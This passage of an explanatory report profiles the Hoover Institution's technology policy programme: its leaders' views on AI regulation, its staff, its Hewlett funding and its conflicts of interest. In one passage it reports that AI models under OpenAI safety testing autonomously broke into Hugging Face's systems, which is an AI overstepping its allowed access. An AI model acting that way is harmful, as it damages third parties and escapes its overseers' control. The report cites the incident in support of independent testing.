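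The State Department has also drawn on a TPA scholar, D'Amico, who joined a group that advises the American delegation to the United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, according to the Hoover Institution. The group's subjects include what data satellite operators should share and whether an international body should coordinate the sharing. The position gives him a channel to policymakers, although he also runs a Stanford laboratory that works on NASA missions and might have been invited without his Hoover affiliation. No bill, regulation or independent review seems to credit the TPA with changing a policy.

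### What its leaders say about AI

Rice prefers light regulation of AI, which she has contrasted with the European Union's "burdensome" rules. China is a large part of her reasoning. At the Senate event in 2025, she said that the Soviet Union was a military giant but weak in technology and business, while China is strong in all three and closely tied to the world economy. She concluded that advancing quickly in frontier technologies was the best way to protect American security.

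In January 2026, Rice also argued that it is better for the United States to lead in a new technology because, in a democracy, a free press and elected representatives can ask questions about it and hold people to account. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on reporters and legislators being able to find out what AI systems do. If light regulation lets companies disclose little, it could weaken the accountability that Rice counts as a democratic advantage.

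SETR makes a similar point about regulation in its short video on AI. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, SETR warns of job losses and of fake videos that could manipulate voters, but also tells policymakers to make sure that regulation doesn't delay AI's benefits.

When Hoover announced the Tech Futures Lab, Zegart said that fear, "herd thinking" and "evidence-free conjecture" too often drive discussion of technology risk, making leaders more likely to be taken by surprise. She gave no examples, so it is hard to judge whom she meant or whether the criticism is fair.

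Hard evidence for one kind of risk came five months later, in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing its models for safety, they autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Zegart discussed the incident that October on a podcast with Colin Kahl, who directs Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) lists among their topics the concentrated power of AI companies and why the most advanced models need independent testing. Such testing would replace some of the conjecture Zegart had complained about with evidence. It is also compatible with Rice's position if companies agree to it, but less so if the government has to force them. Independent testing is getting harder, though. Axios reported that the pace of development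 and the cost of computing power were already straining the researchers who evaluate advanced models.

The TPA's emphasis on competition with China could leave less room for safety and international cooperation. Hickenlooper mentioned both at the 2025 launch, though he wasn't criticising SETR. He said people don't talk enough about alliances, called some European research vital to American success, and asked for independent evaluation as AI changes. He was also reluctant to call the Chinese "adversaries", though he conceded the word was "pretty real".

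Speakers at the biotechnology summit offered a possible reply when they repeatedly said that the best way to secure biology is to lead in it. A leading country can build defences first and has more say over standards. But leadership doesn't remove dangers that any country can create for all the others, such as debris from a single satellite collision. D'Amico's team accepts this for space and calls for international cooperation, though it wants the United States to set the standards.

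## Who leads it, who works there and who pays for it?

Amy Zegart leads the TPA with a staff of eight. Another 29 fellows and professors contribute, and most of them also have other jobs. The Hewlett Foundation, a private charity in California, has given $2.5 million for part of the work. Hoover presumably pays for most of the rest, but its accounts have no separate line for the TPA.

### Amy Zegart

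Zegart is known for studying how intelligence agencies fail. She wrote *Spying Blind* (2007), on the CIA and the FBI before the 11 September 2001 attacks, and *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022), a bestseller on the history and future of American intelligence. According to the Hoover Institution, she teaches about a hundred Stanford students a year how new technologies are changing espionage.

The Tech Futures Lab, which tries to anticipate technological surprises, follows from this research. Zegart leads it with Herbert Lin, and Maria Langan-Riekhof, a visiting fellow, is helping develop it. According to the Hoover Institution, Langan-Riekhof spent more than thirty years in American intelligence and once led the CIA's Red Cell, a unit whose job was to challenge the agency's long-held assumptions.

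Zegart also spent several years as a consultant at McKinsey, served on the staff of the National Security Council and advised a presidential campaign on foreign policy. Her degrees are in East Asian studies and political science, so the TPA depends on others for its technical judgements.

Besides her work at the TPA, she runs Hoover's Oster National Security Affairs Fellows Program and holds posts at HAI and the Freeman Spogli Institute. Hoover used to list her as chair of Stanford's steering committee on AI and international security, but left this out of her November 2026 biography, so she may no longer hold that role.

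### Staff and fellows

The eight staff mostly organise and support other people's research. Donna Obeid, a senior research programme manager, runs the TPA's strategic initiatives with help from a programme assistant, Shila Cedron. Taylor McLamb supports Zegart's research, while Elena Demas plans conferences and other events. McLamb and Demas also work for the national security fellows.

The other four are research assistants near the start of their careers. The Hoover Institution says that two graduated in 2026 and a third is on leave from a master's program at Stanford. The fourth, Abby Sim, was an intelligence analyst at US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces.

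Martin Giles, the assistant director who opened the launch event in June 2025, was no longer on the staff list by October 2026, and no one else was listed as assistant director.

The TPA's senior researchers are its fellows. In November 2026 Hoover listed ten besides Zegart, five of them Stanford professors who work in bioengineering, aeronautics, electrical engineering or robotics. The others include Steven Koonin, a physicist who was chief scientist at BP and then an undersecretary of energy under President Obama, and Dan Berkenstock, who founded the satellite company Skybox Imaging and sold it to Google for $500 million.

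Hoover also listed thirteen visiting fellows, many of them from government. The best known is Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister. Others include Jay Raymond, the first head of the US Space Force, and Sue Gordon, formerly the second-ranking official in the office that oversees American intelligence. The list may be incomplete, because it leaves out Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA who Hoover says will be "a core contributor" to the TPA.

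The accelerator also has six affiliated faculty members, who are Stanford professors listed without a Hoover title. They include Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on aeronautics and computer science, and Rob Reich, who studies the ethics of technology.

Hoover doesn't state which budget pays each person, but their titles give a rough idea. The eight staff work for the TPA, although it shares some of them. Research fellow Max Lamparth also seems to belong to it directly, because Hoover describes his post as "at" the TPA. Most of the other fellows hold general Hoover appointments, and the professors have their own departments and laboratories. The visiting fellows may contribute anything from a major project to an occasional talk. The TPA is therefore a small office with a large network, and the number of people listed on its page is a poor guide to how much work it can do.

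Allison Okamura, a science fellow in spring 2025, is now a joint senior fellow, which ties her more closely to Hoover. Her move suggests that the science fellowships can lead to senior posts.

### The people who work on AI

Max Lamparth is the TPA's main AI researcher. He trained as a physicist in Heidelberg and Munich and switched to researching language models in 2022. He studies how these models learn human preferences, how to understand their internal workings, and how to make them reliable when their answers are hard to check. According to his profile at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he also created the university's introductory course on AI safety.

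Lamparth is probably the AI appointment that Hoover promised. In its 2025 annual report, the Hoover Institution said the TPA would recruit "Hoover's first fellow devoted to the study of artificial intelligence". Lamparth wrote on social media that he had started on 1 September, and he is the only one of the ten fellows whose biography gives AI as his main subject. The report describes the appointment as still to come, although it also mentions an event on 1 October 2025, after he had started. Hoover may have written the passage earlier, or may have had someone else in mind. Hoover doesn't call Lamparth its first AI fellow in his biography or in a mid-2026 interview with him.

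In that interview, published by the Hoover Institution, Lamparth told Obeid that AI is most useful where people can check the results, as in code and mathematics. He is more doubtful about military decisions and mental health support, where mistakes have serious consequences and there may be no clear right answer. He fears that companies and governments will adopt AI too early in such areas because each thinks a rival will do so first.

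He also wants stronger oversight than the light regulation Condoleezza Rice has called for. He proposes reliability targets, independent audits and clear legal liability when a model causes harm. His case for outside audits rests partly on *Evaluation Cards*, a project he helped build. It found that about 96 per cent of published AI test results lacked basic information needed to reproduce them, and that the problem was worst when developers evaluated their own models. The missing information is a good reason not to rely on companies' own reports, though it doesn't prove that the results are wrong.

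Lamparth shares one concern with supporters of light regulation. He thinks the worst mistake would be rules that only one or two leading AI companies could afford to follow, because they would lock out competitors. He would base obligations on how risky a system is. This would be hard to do well because someone has to judge the risk, and the companies usually know the most about it.

The others who matter most for AI policy come to it from neighbouring fields:

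- Herbert Lin studies cybersecurity, especially how states use cyberattacks. He worked for the House Armed Services Committee and then spent 24 years at the National Research Council, which advises the government on science.
- Mark Horowitz designs computer hardware. He helped start Rambus, a company that develops fast connections between memory and processors, which matter a great deal for running large AI models.
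- Anne Neuberger was a deputy national security advisor from 2021 to 2025 and handled parts of the White House's AI policy. Before that, she led the cybersecurity directorate of the National Security Agency.
- Mike Kuiken advised Senator Chuck Schumer on national security when Schumer was majority leader. According to the Hoover Institution, he designed the strategy for passing the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip factories, and helped set up the Senate's forums on AI.

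These four know a lot about security, hardware and how Washington works, but none of them mainly studies how AI models behave. The TPA can draw on other Stanford experts through SETR and HAI, but among its own fellows it relies heavily on Lamparth for expertise in model behavior.

### The Hewlett grant

The Hewlett Foundation's $2.5 million grant, which Hoover announced on 10 February 2026, is the clearest evidence of who pays for the TPA. It will launch the Tech Futures Lab and support Tech Track II. Hoover didn't announce how long the money must last or how much goes to each, so it is hard to work out what the grant adds to the TPA's yearly spending.

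Vanderbilt University (2026) announced a Hewlett grant of the same size on the same day. It is using the money to build a system for testing how AI-driven influence campaigns work, and plans to release it to others trying to counter them. Vanderbilt's result should be easier to judge, because others can use the system and see whether it works. Hoover's lab will mainly produce exercises and analysis, and their value may not be clear until a surprise happens or doesn't.

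RealClearPolicy's *AI Governance Gap Needs Oversight* (2026) says the foundation made the two grants to help prevent strategic surprise and defend American companies and consumers against large cyberattacks, and calls this "practical, non-ideological problem-solving". The foundation evidently doesn't think Hoover's political reputation rules it out as a partner. But Hewlett made the grant before the lab had produced anything, so it was judging what the lab might do.

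In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a programme through which it aims to spend $100 million by 2031 on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The programme builds on $10 million of exploratory grants announced in February, a quarter of which went to Hoover. The foundation planned another $10 million of exploratory grants for the rest of 2026.

Hewlett says the $100 million will support universities, think tanks and other independent institutions in the United States and abroad, but it isn't promised to Hoover. Hoover could well apply, because two of the programme's aims are to protect essential services such as power grids and to reduce the security risks of new technologies. The third aim, helping American states and other countries develop rules for technology, seems to fit less well with the TPA, whose mission is to advance American interests.

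The TPA also funds other researchers. In April 2026 the TPA and HAI invited Stanford scholars to propose projects on AI and geopolitics, each led by one technical expert and one from the social sciences or humanities. The two organizations chose three and gave each $100,000, according to Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026). One team will use an AI interviewer to compare American and Chinese opinions of AI. Another will study whether AI agents built on American and Chinese models reach different conclusions about trade policy.

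Zegart leads the third project with Kochenderfer. They plan to build AI agents that search documents, videos and satellite images for signs of secret nuclear programmes. The subject suits them both, and Hoover had already announced a plan to look for such signs in thermal satellite images. But Zegart also heads a programme that helped pay for the grants. Stanford HAI doesn't name the people who chose the projects, so it isn't clear whether she took part in the decision.

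### Hoover's own money

Hoover's 2025 annual report is the best guide to the money behind its programmes. It was still the newest on the list in the Hoover Institution's *Annual Reports* in August 2026, and a later one doesn't seem to have appeared since. It gives Hoover's operating revenue for the year to 31 August 2025 as $111.4 million:

| Source | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Expendable gifts | $54.0 million | 48% |
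| Endowment payout | $47.4 million | 43% |
| Stanford support | $5.0 million | 4% |
| Miscellaneous income | $2.7 million | 2% |
| Sponsored research | $2.3 million | 2% |

Expendable gifts are donations that Hoover can spend now. Donors restricted $24.4 million of them to particular purposes and let Hoover decide how to use the other $29.6 million. The endowment payout is the part of Hoover's invested donations that it may spend each year. Past and present donors therefore supplied about nine-tenths of the revenue.

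Stanford's support equaled nearly 4 per cent of Hoover's expenses, about twice the share Rice cited in 2021. The two figures may not cover the same things, but Stanford's contribution is small by either figure.

Hoover spent $130.0 million that year, more than its revenue. It says it took $18.3 million from unrestricted reserves because it had to keep some of the restricted money for later use. Its endowment was worth $921 million, so this doesn't mean it was in financial trouble, but its unrestricted money was tighter than the total suggests. Hoover says it will tie future growth to programmes that already have funding, which should make gifts for a named purpose, like Hewlett's, more valuable to the TPA.

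The accounts don't show how much the TPA costs, because they don't break down Hoover's $79.5 million of research spending by programme. Even a separate line for the TPA might leave out the salaries of fellows whom Hoover pays from other funds, and the work that professors do for SETR as part of their Stanford jobs. The Hewlett grant, which came after the end of the financial year, equals about 2 per cent of Hoover's annual spending, but could be a lot for a programme with eight staff.

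Hoover also uses the TPA's work to raise money. People who request a copy of SETR from Hoover's fundraising site reach a page that thanks them and asks for a donation. *Letter From Condoleezza Rice* tells donors about SETR and Zegart's research on DeepSeek, then discusses education and the national debt. Neither page names a donor to SETR or shows how much such appeals raise.

### How independent is it?

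The Hoover Institution promises "independent scholarship, free from political pressure" on the page that asks SETR's readers for donations. That promise does not specifically cover commercial pressure, which matters because several people connected with the TPA also have ties to technology or defence companies.

Thomas Siebel has the most links to the programme. He founded the software company Siebel Systems and has led C3.ai, which sells AI software. He is a Hoover overseer and one of SETR's ten advisers, and Horowitz and Okamura both hold senior fellowships named after him. His support extends beyond the TPA, since the legal scholar Eugene Volokh holds a third Siebel fellowship at Hoover. The investor Mary Meeker is also an overseer and a SETR adviser. Lin's fellowship is named after another overseer, Hank J. Holland.

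Siebel, a company founder, helps to fund the researchers and also advises on their main publication, so he could have some influence over what they write, but there is no good evidence that he has used his position in this way. Named fellowships are usually funded by permanent endowments, which donors can't simply take back if they dislike what a fellow writes. This gives the fellow more protection than a gift that must be renewed every year, although Hoover may still hope for further donations. SETR's other advisers include the former defence secretary Robert Gates and the physicist Steven Chu, a former energy secretary, so the board isn't made up only of business people.

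Zegart's own main tie is to Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, a military contractor that works on hypersonic systems and radar. She sits on its board, and the company nominated her for re-election in May 2026. In its proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, Kratos warns that cuts or delays in military spending could hurt it and describes its outreach to members of Congress, which focuses on long-term defence budgets. As a director, Zegart has a duty to the company's shareholders, and public companies normally pay their directors.

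This matters because the TPA advises the government on defence technology. More military spending on new technology could benefit Kratos, but the TPA's defence project mainly tries to help start-ups, some of which may compete with Kratos. Kratos already complains that many new defence companies are trying to hire from the same limited pool of qualified people. Zegart's seat gives her an interest in the subject, but we can't infer from it which policies she would favour.

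Berkenstock's ties are closer to what he recommends. He is a director of several venture-backed aerospace start-ups, and he co-wrote the TPA paper that urges the government to fit its innovation awards to start-ups' fundraising. That change could help companies like those he serves. But he understands the problem because he raised more than $100 million for Skybox, and someone without that experience might have missed it. The proposal should be judged on whether it gets better equipment to soldiers.

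Anthropic, a leading AI company that develops the Claude models, set up a council of former senators and security officials in August 2025, and ExecutiveBiz lists Kuiken as a member. Reuters reported that Anthropic wanted closer relations with Washington and allied governments. According to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, the council will also help the company find uses for AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and science. Kuiken also runs a consultancy for company founders and investors, and is vice chair of a government commission on the security risks of economic ties with China.

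Hoover lists the outside positions that Zegart, Berkenstock and Kuiken hold in their biographies, so readers can take them into account. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, though, and a busy congressional aide may not look up who wrote every briefing.

The best argument for accepting such ties is that companies now know things about technology that governments don't. According to Morgan, Zegart and Colin Kahl discussed on the October 2026 podcast how the shift of expertise to private companies leaves blind spots in national defence. A programme that kept its distance from industry would have the same blind spots. But this is a better reason to talk to companies than to hold a paid position at one, since executives can explain their technology without putting a scholar on their board.

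Despite the TPA's links with Anthropic, Lamparth criticized the company in his interview with Obeid. He accused it of restricting academic AI researchers' use of its best models, and of at first making the models less capable at AI research without telling users. He warned that companies that behave like this could end up deciding which research is possible. Kuiken is a visiting fellow and probably has no authority over Lamparth, so this was not a hard test of the TPA's independence. A TPA paper that went against the interests of Kratos or a major Hoover donor would be a harder test.
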